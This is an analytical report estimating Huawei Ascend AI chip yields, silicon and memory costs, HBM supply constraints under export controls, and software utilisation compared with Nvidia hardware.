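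Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the average number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die.

The exponential comes from assuming that defects fall independently and at random. If we divide a die into n tiny squares, each has a probability of D × A ÷ n of containing a defect. The die works only if every square is free of defects, which has a probability of (1 − D × A ÷ n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−D × A). Doubling the area therefore squares the yield, so a process that yields 70% on one die yields 49% on a die twice as large.

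Epoch AI supplies a starting point for Huawei. To show why stacking large dies is difficult, it assumed a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 square millimetres. Solving the formula for D gives

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 137 = 0.0026 defects per mm²

or about one defect for every 384 square millimetres. An Ascend 950 die has an area of about 400 square millimetres, so it would catch slightly more than one defect on average, and 35% of the dies would catch none. A 910C die, at about 665 square millimetres, would catch 1.7 on average, and 18% would catch none.

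The number of whole dies that fit on a wafer also falls as the dies get larger. For a round wafer of diameter d, a common approximation is

N = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Average defects per die | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
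|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 0.36 | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 1.04 | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 1.73 | 18% | 80 | 14 |

The 950 and the 910C each need two dies, so a wafer supplies about 25 of the newer 950s but only seven 910Cs. Huawei cut the silicon in each chip by 40% and would get more than three times as many chips from a wafer, which supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield.

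This assumes that the factory tests each die before packaging and discards the bad ones. If it paired untested dies instead, both dies in a 950 would work only 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35), and the wafer would produce about nine working chips.

### The cost of the silicon in a two-die chip

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the 950's dies but does not publish its wafer prices. An earlier purchase gives a rough guide to the price. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei got around US export controls by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo. TSMC made them with its 7-nanometre process, which is broadly comparable to SMIC's capabilities. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of Ascend dies that Huawei received from TSMC at more than 2.9 million.

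If both figures describe the same purchases, Huawei paid about $170 per die. If the 2.9 million includes all dies, even defective ones, Huawei bought about 36,000 wafers at 80 dies per wafer, for nearly $14,000 each. If it includes only working dies, and half of all dies worked, Huawei bought twice as many wafers for about $7,000 each. A round figure of $10,000 per wafer lies between these two estimates.

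At that price, the silicon works out as follows:

- Ascend 950: $10,000 ÷ 25 = $400 per chip
- Ascend 910C: $10,000 ÷ 7 = about $1,400 per chip

Some chips also fail during packaging. Epoch AI assumes an 80% packaging yield for earlier Ascends, and dividing by 0.8 raises the costs to $500 and about $1,800. (A failed package may also waste the memory attached to it, which is worth more than the processor dies.)

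SMIC's wafers probably cost more than TSMC's did. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to build up fine patterns in several passes, which slows production and adds steps where something can go wrong. But even if a wafer cost $20,000, the silicon in a 950 would cost about $1,000 after packaging losses, less than 3% of the price quoted for a 950DT. The silicon in a 910C made entirely by SMIC would cost $3,500, about a fifth of the price of a board.

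The other 97% of the 950DT's price covers memory, packaging, testing, the rest of the card, Huawei's design costs and its profit. An error in the yield estimate therefore has little direct effect on the estimated cost of a 950DT. It has a much larger effect on the estimate of how many chips a factory can make, since halving the yield halves the output from the same wafers.

### Why published yields disagree

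Published yield estimates for Huawei's AI chips are higher than these calculated ones. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a yield of close to 40%, and analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho have estimated about 30%, while the calculation gives 18% for the 910C, the main Ascend chip at the time. Patel and colleagues call SMIC's yields on this class of process poor, and their production forecasts assume lower yields than those of TSMC, Intel or Samsung. However, they consider these assumptions conservative and think SMIC's yields will very likely be higher.

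The assumption behind the 18% is uncertain. Epoch AI chose 70% for the phone chip to illustrate a point about stacking and did not present it as a measurement. A 40% yield on a 665 mm² die implies a defect density of 0.0014 per mm², about half the earlier figure. At that density, a 950 die would yield 58%, and the silicon in a finished 950 would cost $240 before packaging losses instead of $400. Mizuho's 30% implies a 48% yield on the 950 die and a cost of about $290.

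Defects also tend to cluster, so some dies have several and others have none. The exponential formula doesn't account for this, so it underestimates the yield of large dies. A common alternative, Y = (1 + D × A ÷ 2)^−2, allows for moderate clustering. Fitted to the same phone chip with a 70% yield, it gives 41% for the 950 die and 26% for the 910C die, which closes much of the gap to Mizuho's estimate.

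The reported percentages may also refer to either dies or finished chips. Die yield is the share of dies that pass their tests, while package yield is the share of assembled chips that work. If 40% of dies and 80% of packages work, the overall yield is 32%. The *Financial Times* and Mizuho figures could therefore both be right, with one describing dies and the other finished chips. If the 40% already includes packaging losses, an 80% package yield would imply a die yield of 50%.

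Manufacturers can also sell imperfect dies. An accelerator contains many copies of the same computing core, so if a defect lands on one, the manufacturer can switch that core off and sell the die as a slower model. In the random-defect model, the probability of exactly one defect is D × A × exp(−D × A). For the 910C die this is 31%, while the probability of no defects is 18%. If Huawei could sell about three quarters of the dies with a single defect, the share of sellable dies would rise from 18% to 40% with no change in manufacturing quality.

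For the 950 die, perfect and single-defect dies together make up 72% of the total. Huawei seems to sell partly disabled chips, since both the Atlas 350 and the Atlas 650E server run at 78% of the 950's announced rate. If the reduction comes from switching off defective cores, the buyer gets less computing from each chip, but the factory gets many more saleable chips from each wafer. A cost estimate therefore has to combine either the 72% yield with the reduced rate of 1.56 PFLOP/s, or the lower yield of perfect dies alone with the full 2 PFLOP/s. Combining the 72% yield with the full rate would make the 950 look cheaper than it is.

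TSMC, rather than SMIC, made some of these dies. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC logic dies in the 910C. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Those shipments needed about 2 million working dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. The 2.9 million dies from TSMC could have supplied all of them.

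SMIC was making Ascend dies in the same years, so the mix is unknown. A yield calculated from finished 910Cs is therefore weak evidence of SMIC's yield unless someone has separated its dies from TSMC's. The mix also affects cost. If the $170 that Huawei paid TSMC was for a working die, a 910C's two TSMC dies cost it about $340, roughly a quarter of the estimate for SMIC. Huawei can't count on getting more dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about mid-2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use it up this year.

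The published yield figures are also getting old. The 40% figure dates from early 2025, and SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, a newer version of its process. Yields may have risen since then as SMIC gained experience, or fallen because of the newer process. A range of 35% to 60% for the 950 die is about as precise as the evidence allows.

### Whether to use price or manufacturing cost

A private company that needs computing should use the price it would actually pay, after any volume discount or subsidy. It can't buy a 950DT for the cost of its silicon, or even for the full cost of making one, because it also has to pay Huawei's profit. If a local government covers a fifth of the bill, a 250,000-yuan card costs the company 200,000 yuan.

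A government deciding for the country as a whole may count costs differently. When a Chinese laboratory pays Huawei more than a card costs to make, the difference stays in China. The cost to the country is the labour, materials, electricity and machine time that went into the card, plus whatever Huawei paid foreigners for parts. Memory bought from smugglers counts at its full inflated price, and a governed Nvidia chip counts at its full price, because that money leaves China.

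Suppose that a 950DT takes $12,000 of resources to make, an illustrative figure, and that a governed B300 costs $40,000. For work limited by memory bandwidth, two 950DTs replace one B300. A company would pay about $74,500 for two 950DTs at the quoted price, so it has good reason to want the B300. The government compares the B300's $40,000 with the $24,000 of resources needed to make two 950DTs, so it has reason to prefer Huawei's chip. Neither comparison includes the cost of servers and power.

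A count of resources should also include factories. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. A wafer price based on TSMC's sales excludes that spending. Spread over five years and the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, the equipment would add nearly $1,000 to the cost of each chip, more than double the estimated $400 for the 950's silicon. The Ascends' true share of the equipment cost is uncertain, because the equipment will also make other products and Huawei's own factories were not yet producing Ascends in volume when Patel and colleagues wrote.

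Once the money for a factory is spent, though, making one more chip does not add to that cost. A government should therefore include the cost of factories when deciding whether to build the industry, but leave it out when the factories already exist and it is deciding how to supply a particular laboratory.

Even for a government, manufacturing cost is the right input only if Huawei can make additional chips at that cost. If a memory shortage fixes the number of 950DTs, giving two cards to one laboratory takes them from another, and the country loses whatever the second laboratory would have done with them. That laboratory was willing to pay about $37,000 for each card, so the market price is a better measure of the loss than the $12,000 of resources. The same reasoning applies when Huawei trains models on its own chips, because it could have sold every card it keeps.

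## Memory supply and the cost of one more chip

The September quote of about $37,000 for an Ascend 950DT applies to cards that Huawei can supply. A buyer deciding whether to tamper with a governed chip needs to know what an additional card would cost, which can be much more than the list price during a shortage.

Suppose a manufacturer has memory for three chips at $2,000 per chip and has to pay $16,000 on the grey market for the memory in a fourth. Its average memory cost is $5,500 per chip, and its marginal cost is $16,000. If it sets its price to recover the average, a fifth customer sees an attractive price but can't get a chip, because the memory for it would cost another $16,000. The buyer's real alternative to tampering is the marginal domestic chip, which is the next accelerator the buyer could obtain beyond current supply, at what it would cost to obtain.

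The list price is a good guide to the marginal cost only if the seller raises it until demand matches supply. Huawei has raised its prices, but apparently not that far. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. Those customers pay the marginal price of memory directly, whatever Huawei charges for the rest of the card. Smaller suppliers are rationing too. Reuters reported that the Chinese chip designer Iluvatar CoreX had diverted processors meant for its own use to ByteDance.

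A buyer may also have to wait, which costs money even if the price stays the same. The Bernstein figures in the previous section imply that an Ascend 950 earns about 41,000 yuan a month after costs. A three-month delay would therefore cost the buyer about 123,000 yuan in lost earnings, or half the quoted price of a 950DT.

### The stockpile and what replaces it

The shortage is mainly of HBM. Three companies outside China (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's stockpile from all suppliers at 13 million stacks. That is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight stacks each.

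Huawei has been drawing on this stock ever since. Patel and colleagues expected the shortage to be felt by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use up its share in 2026. After that, Chinese chipmakers will depend on smuggled HBM and two domestic producers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and the much smaller XMC.

CXMT is a large manufacturer of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is built. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly, since ordinary DRAM now earns higher margins, but Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to override this.

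Only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E, the generation of memory used in Nvidia's H200 and B300, meets specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If both companies get the same number of chips from each wafer, CXMT would need 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same usable output. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E would cost more than its foreign rivals' and performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests.

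### Epoch AI's estimate by source of memory

Epoch AI based its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 on how many chips each source of memory could support. The table breaks the estimate down by source. The last two columns are calculated from the chips' announced specifications.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 31% |
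| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 | 36% |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 25% |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 8% |

The H100-equivalents add up to 870,000, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000.

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones and laptops. The 950PR went into mass production early in 2026, when CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM. The chip has as much memory as a 910C but half the bandwidth. In a purported photograph of it, the memory modules also sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Epoch AI says CXMT may instead have designed a custom type of memory.

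This design lets Huawei sell a prefill chip without using any HBM. The figure of 750,000 comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship, so it is less certain than it looks. The main outside check on Epoch AI's total has the same weakness, because it is a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends.

**The 910C.** Epoch AI's calculation for the stockpile can be reproduced in four steps:

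- Stockpile: 13 million stacks × 16 GB = 208 million GB
- Huawei's assumed share: 80%, or 166 million GB
- Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB
- Remainder: about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 working 910Cs

The third step divides by 0.8 because a fifth of packages fail, and the memory in them is lost. The last step also accounts for this loss.

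The result is very sensitive to Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. With a 70% share, the memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026 would support only 150,000 chips, compared with 410,000 at 90%. Below about 58%, it would have had none left. The calculation subtracts one large uncertain number from another, so a modest error in either has a big effect on the difference.

Memory smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put this memory into that year's 910Cs, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

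**The 950DT with smuggled HBM.** No one outside the trade has counted smuggled HBM stacks, so Epoch AI estimated the number from the financial accounts of two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part in the smuggling. It treated their revenue above a normal baseline as sales of smuggled HBM, divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assumed Huawei received 80% of the resulting amount. Epoch AI calls this estimate "highly speculative".

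Working backwards from 80,000 chips at an 80% packaging yield gives about $180 million of excess revenue. If the distributors charged $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent only 40,000 chips. The extra revenue may also have had an innocent cause, especially since memory prices rose everywhere that year. But the method misses any smuggling that didn't pass through these two companies. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, but that other channels might exist.

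**The 950DT with Chinese HBM.** Epoch AI started from the forecasts of CXMT's HBM wafer production, assumed Huawei would get 75% of the output, and added all of XMC's output, which it estimated at a tenth of CXMT's. It treated 30,000 wafers a month as the rate at the end of 2026 rather than the year's average, and allowed five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These two adjustments cut the estimate to a quarter. The reduction is reasonable because, if CXMT increases production steadily, roughly 100,000 wafers can end up in chips by December 2026, compared with 360,000 for a full year at the final rate.

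Even so, 240,000 looks too high, because CXMT has progressed more slowly than the forecasts assumed. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in January that technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese equipment were delaying CXMT's mass production. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that the company had placed no orders for mass production of HBM3, which it had planned to launch in the first half of 2026. In late October, one of Reuters' sources expected limited production of HBM3E to begin within two months. With a five-month lag, little of that memory could reach a finished chip before spring 2027.

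*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume at the end of November. It also notes that Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. That memory could be foreign, or it could be Chinese memory that outsiders have failed to notice.

Halving the 240,000 would reduce Huawei's total computing output in 2026 by only 7%, so it would barely affect national comparisons. It would matter far more to buyers who need fast memory for decode or training, because the supply of 950DTs would fall from 320,000 to 200,000. DeepSeek alone reportedly plans to install at least 160,000, though it may not want them all this year.

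### How the price of memory affects the price of a chip

The memory in one working chip costs

memory cost = capacity × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The division by packaging yield covers the memory lost in failed packages, assuming that nobody recovers it.

The 96 GB and 144 GB versions of the 950DT have the same bandwidth and four memory stacks each, or 24 GB and 36 GB per stack. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version uses stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve.

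At Epoch AI's $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack would cost $360 and a 36 GB stack $540. A Shenzhen broker told the technology news site The Information, whose reporting Stan summarises, that an HBM3E unit sold for several hundred dollars in China a year ago and now costs about $4,000. The earlier price is consistent with Epoch AI's figure. If a unit is one stack, the current price is $167 per gigabyte for a 24 GB stack or $111 for a 36 GB stack.

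| Price per GB | Memory in a 96 GB chip | Memory in a 144 GB chip | 96 GB, with packaging losses | 144 GB, with packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $1,440 | $2,160 | $1,800 | $2,700 |
| $60 | $5,760 | $8,640 | $7,200 | $10,800 |
| $111 | $10,700 | $16,000 | $13,300 | $20,000 |
| $167 | $16,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

Each additional $10 per gigabyte of memory adds $1,200 to the cost of the smaller chip and $1,800 to the larger one. Memory is a minor part of the price of a card quoted at $37,000 if it costs $15 per gigabyte, but between a third and four fifths of that quote at the broker's price.

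The broker's figure comes from one anonymous trader in a market where no one publishes volumes, and Huawei may well pay less for large quantities. Still, the figure fits other evidence. In September, Reuters' sources said grey-market HBM typically cost several times what buyers outside China paid. Huawei also raised the 950DT's price by about $6,000 to $12,000 between July and September. If memory caused the whole increase, its price rose by $34 to $69 per gigabyte for a 144 GB chip, or $52 to $103 for a 96 GB chip. That two-month rise is plausible if the price per gigabyte increased by $100 or more over the year.

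The September quote may not reflect November's memory price. To estimate the cost of a marginal 950DT, a buyer can add the difference:

marginal price = quoted price + capacity × (current memory price − memory price in the quote) ÷ packaging yield

If Huawei based its quote on memory at $60 per gigabyte and more memory now costs $111, the next card would cost about $43,000 with 96 gigabytes or $46,000 with 144. Only Huawei knows what memory price it assumed. If it already assumed grey-market prices, the next card would cost the quoted price.

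The HBM shortage favours the smaller version of the chip. From 14.4 million gigabytes of HBM, Huawei could make 150,000 of the 96 GB chips but only 100,000 of the 144 GB ones, ignoring packaging losses. Each chip has the same bandwidth, so the smaller version provides 50% more total bandwidth from the same memory. However, it has less room for the KV caches of simultaneous users, which lowers utilisation in decode.

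The 950PR doesn't depend on the HBM market, but it is still exposed to the wider memory shortage. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT's average DRAM price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters up to early 2026, more than quadrupling overall. This probably explains much of the 950PR's price rise. Its list price is still a better guide to its marginal cost than the 950DT's is, because CXMT makes LPDDR in volume and Huawei doesn't have to buy more from smugglers.

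The 910C, by contrast, depends on a stockpile of older-generation memory stacks. These don't fit the 950DT, so Huawei can use them only in older chips. When they run out, Huawei will need grey-market memory to make another 910C, and the current price of about $16,400 will be a poor guide to what that chip costs.

Memory will matter even more for Huawei's planned 960DT, which is to have 288 gigabytes. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the chip will largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, although US rules bar both companies from selling that memory to China. At the broker's price, the memory for one chip would cost $32,000 to $48,000 before packaging losses.

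### Why estimates of Huawei's output disagree

Published estimates of Huawei's output differ more than tenfold, mostly because some analysts count the processor dies that Chinese factories could make and others count finished chips with memory.

Patel and colleagues are optimistic about the supply of dies. They estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these figures conservative. Huawei is also building its own factories. This capacity looks ample even at the yields in the previous section, which are on the low side. At 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs per wafer, and with a fifth of packages failing, all 1.5 million of Epoch AI's chips would need about 11,000 wafers a month. That is about a quarter of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, even if none of the dies came from TSMC.

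Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had the memory. They expected CXMT to supply only about 2 million memory stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They are much more optimistic about SMIC than the US government is, but their forecast of how many chips Huawei can finish without foreign memory is lower than most.

That forecast is close to Epoch AI's for the same source. Two million 16 GB stacks contain 32 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI's 240,000 chips imply that CXMT will produce about 34 million, allowing for packaging losses and other customers' share. Epoch AI took its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and colleagues work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Epoch AI's total is five times as high because it adds the stockpile, smuggled HBM and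 the 950PR, a chip that Huawei had not yet announced when Patel and colleagues wrote.

Official estimates have moved in the opposite direction. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Six months later the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about press reports on the decision to allow H200 sales. One report indicated that officials had considered an estimate that 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026.

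| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | up to 200,000 | – | Huawei's production capacity |
| Patel and colleagues, actual memory | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Finished chips; for 2026, only those with CXMT's HBM |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited memory | 1,175,000 | over 5 million | Chips that the available dies would allow |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Finished chips with memory from all sources |
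| Estimate cited by the House Select Committee on China | – | "a few million" | 910C capacity |
| McGuire | 800,000 | 2 million | A deliberately generous scenario |

Kessler's figure was probably too low for finished chips, and Patel and colleagues said at the time that it was very inaccurate. It would be plausible as an estimate of SMIC's contribution if SMIC used only about 3,000 wafers a month, or 7% of its advanced capacity, for Ascends and the rest for phone processors and other products. That estimate would exclude the dies Huawei already had from TSMC. The later figure of a few million is plausible for dies but not for finished chips, because no published account of Huawei's memory supply comes close to supporting that many. An official who used the later figure to judge Huawei's competitiveness would have overestimated how many chips a Chinese buyer could get.

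The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI may disagree less about the number of chips than their totals suggest, because B300 equivalents depend on the number format. David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, cited the Institute for Progress's estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s this year. Epoch AI's total is about 350,000 B300s in FP8, but in FP4 its 1.07 million Ascend 950s equal only about 160,000, before counting any 910Cs.

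### Other firms that need the same wafers and memory

Other Chinese accelerator makers need the same scarce parts as Huawei. Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its 590 and 690 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. That would be more than three times its 2025 output. SMIC makes both chips, and only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies work, so each finished chip uses a lot of wafer capacity.

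Memory is probably the tighter limit for Cambricon too. Its 690 reportedly carries 196 gigabytes of HBM3, about as much as two of Huawei's smaller 950DTs. If Cambricon made 100,000 of its chips with Chinese memory, they would use as much as roughly 200,000 of those Huawei chips. Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, are already testing CXMT's HBM3E, according to TrendForce.

Epoch AI expects this competition to reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. If the share were only 50% this year, the number of Huawei chips with Chinese HBM would fall from 240,000 to about 170,000. This matters less to a buyer who can run the same work on either company's chips than it does to Huawei, because the memory still ends up in a domestic accelerator. The total supply of HBM in China is what limits such a buyer. A buyer who has already written software for Ascends can't switch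 so easily.

More producers could eventually ease the shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* forecast that CXMT and XMC would reach volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but said that assembling the stacks could limit their output even if they made enough memory dies. JHICC, another Chinese manufacturer, makes the older HBM2E, mostly for testing and niche uses.

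The marginal domestic chip should become cheaper as these factories improve. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. Prices may take longer to fall, since Micron expects memory to remain scarce beyond 2027. A governed chip that needs new silicon would take years to reach the market, so a designer should compare it with the domestic supply expected around 2030 rather than the shortage of late 2026.

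## Measuring what software takes away

The chip counts so far assume that Huawei's and Nvidia's chips reach the same utilisation. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in practice to be wider than the specifications suggest, because its software is more mature. Published measurements make it possible to estimate the difference:

relative utilisation = throughput ratio ÷ hardware ratio

The throughput ratio is the work an Ascend completes divided by the work an Nvidia chip completes on the same task. The hardware ratio compares their peak arithmetic rates for training and prefill, and their memory bandwidths for decode. If an Ascend has half the peak rate of an Nvidia chip but does only 40% as much work, its relative utilisation is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and a buyer needs 2.5 Ascends rather than two to replace the Nvidia chip.

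### The layers between a model and a chip

Most developers write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which describes the calculation without reference to a particular chip. Several layers of software turn that description into instructions for the hardware. A compiler merges operations so that the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Kernels, small programs written for one kind of chip, carry out the operations. When a model spans many chips, a communication library moves results between them. Nvidia's version of this stack is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN.

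Kernels strongly affect utilisation because they have to fit the chip's circuits. According to *ENEC* (2026), an Ascend core typically has one unit for multiplying matrices and two for simpler vector operations, and data has to pass through a small local buffer before a vector unit can use it. The matrix unit works on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. A matrix 100 numbers wide needs seven blocks across, which cover 112 numbers, so about a tenth of the work is padding. Nvidia's chips have different buffers and circuits, so a kernel tuned for one company's chip doesn't carry over to the other's.

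Accounts of how well CANN works differ a lot. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes CANN as comparable to CUDA and calls porting existing workloads "almost friction-free". *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that moving two demanding workloads to a machine with 16 Ascend 910s took twelve patches to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

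| Layer | CUDA | CANN | What a buyer notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch and vLLM run directly | PyTorch and vLLM run through adapters; Huawei also offers its own framework, MindSpore | Combinations of features that are routine on CUDA may crash |
| Compiler | CUDA Graph and TorchInductor | ACL Graph and Huawei's graph engine | Yu had no compiler that could build new kernels while the model ran |
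| Kernels | Nvidia's libraries and code written in CUDA | Huawei's operator library and code written in Ascend C | Unusual operations may lack a fast kernel |
| Communication | NCCL | HCCL | Fast on Huawei's own large systems |

Huawei has tried to make the kernel layer easier to program. Epoch AI notes that earlier Ascends used a programming model called SIMD, in which one instruction acts on a whole row of numbers. The 950 adds support for SIMT, in which a programmer writes code for a single thread and the chip runs many copies of it. CUDA is built on SIMT, so programmers used to Nvidia chips will find the 950 more familiar than earlier Ascends.

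DeepSeek has done some of the remaining work. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that on 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its tools for writing kernels, multiplying matrices, computing attention and exchanging data between chips. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's ecosystem already mature, while Epoch AI puts CANN years behind CUDA. Either view is plausible, depending on the buyer. A company serving DeepSeek's models on a 950 can use kernels that DeepSeek's engineers wrote, but one running an unusual model on an older Ascend may have to write its own.

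### Training results

Huawei's best published training result comes from a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports over 52% model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) when training a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips. MFU counts only the operations the model needs, not any that the system repeats to save memory. Each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory, which suggests they were 910Bs.

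The team had reached about 43% before it merged kernels and overlapped communication with arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in total for this model's 13.2 trillion tokens. On 910Bs, the improvement would shorten the run from about 92 days to 76.

Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. This saves arithmetic but adds communication, because the experts for one token may sit on different chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% MFU for a 718-billion-parameter model of this kind on about 6,000 Ascends, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 before tuning.

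Even the reported 30% may be too high. The tuned system processed 1.46 million tokens a second, and Zuo and colleagues report that the model uses 39 billion active parameters per token. At six operations per active parameter, each chip completed about 57 TFLOP/s, or 15% of a 910B's FP16 peak. The same calculation also gives about half the reported figure for the untuned system, so Huawei may have counted operations differently or assumed a lower peak. The calculation leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, but that probably doesn't explain a factor of two. Attention accounts for 15–27% of operations in the small models described in *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on using AI to build training software for Ascends and H100s.

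Large training runs on Nvidia chips have commonly reached around 40% utilisation. If we assume that as the baseline, Pangu Ultra's relative utilisation is 1.3, and Pangu Ultra MoE's is 0.75 using the reported figure or about 0.4 using the recalculated one.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's success with its own models therefore didn't transfer to another capable laboratory.

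There has been some progress since. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a trained model, usually with far less data than the original training, but this run updated every parameter, so it still required substantial memory and communication. DoNews' *华为昇腾910C芯片成功完成1.6万亿DeepSeek全参数后训练* lists a Huawei team and researchers from three Shenzhen institutions among the participants.

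Completing the run shows that the software can handle a model of that size, but not how efficiently it does so. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

### Serving models on the 910C

The most quoted inference figure is DeepSeek's early finding that a 910C achieves about 60% of an H100's performance. It is usually quoted without a model, number format or batch size, so it is unclear whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limited the chips. The 910C has 76% of the H100's FP16 rate and about 96% of its memory bandwidth, so the finding implies a relative utilisation of 0.79 if arithmetic was the limit, or 0.63 if bandwidth was.

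Zuo and colleagues give much more detail. They served DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter mixture of experts, on 256 of the 384 Ascend 910s in a Huawei CloudMatrix system, with 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They compared their results with published results for Nvidia chips. SGLang, in the table, is an open-source serving program.

| System | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decode, tokens per second per chip |
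|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| SGLang, H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| DeepSeek, H800, test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| DeepSeek, H800, live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

Each Ascend therefore did about 90% as much work as an H100 running SGLang in both stages. The paper emphasises throughput per TFLOP/s of peak compute, which is higher for the Ascend. Forrester, an analyst firm, turned this into a claim that each Ascend has better throughput than an H100, which the paper's figures contradict.

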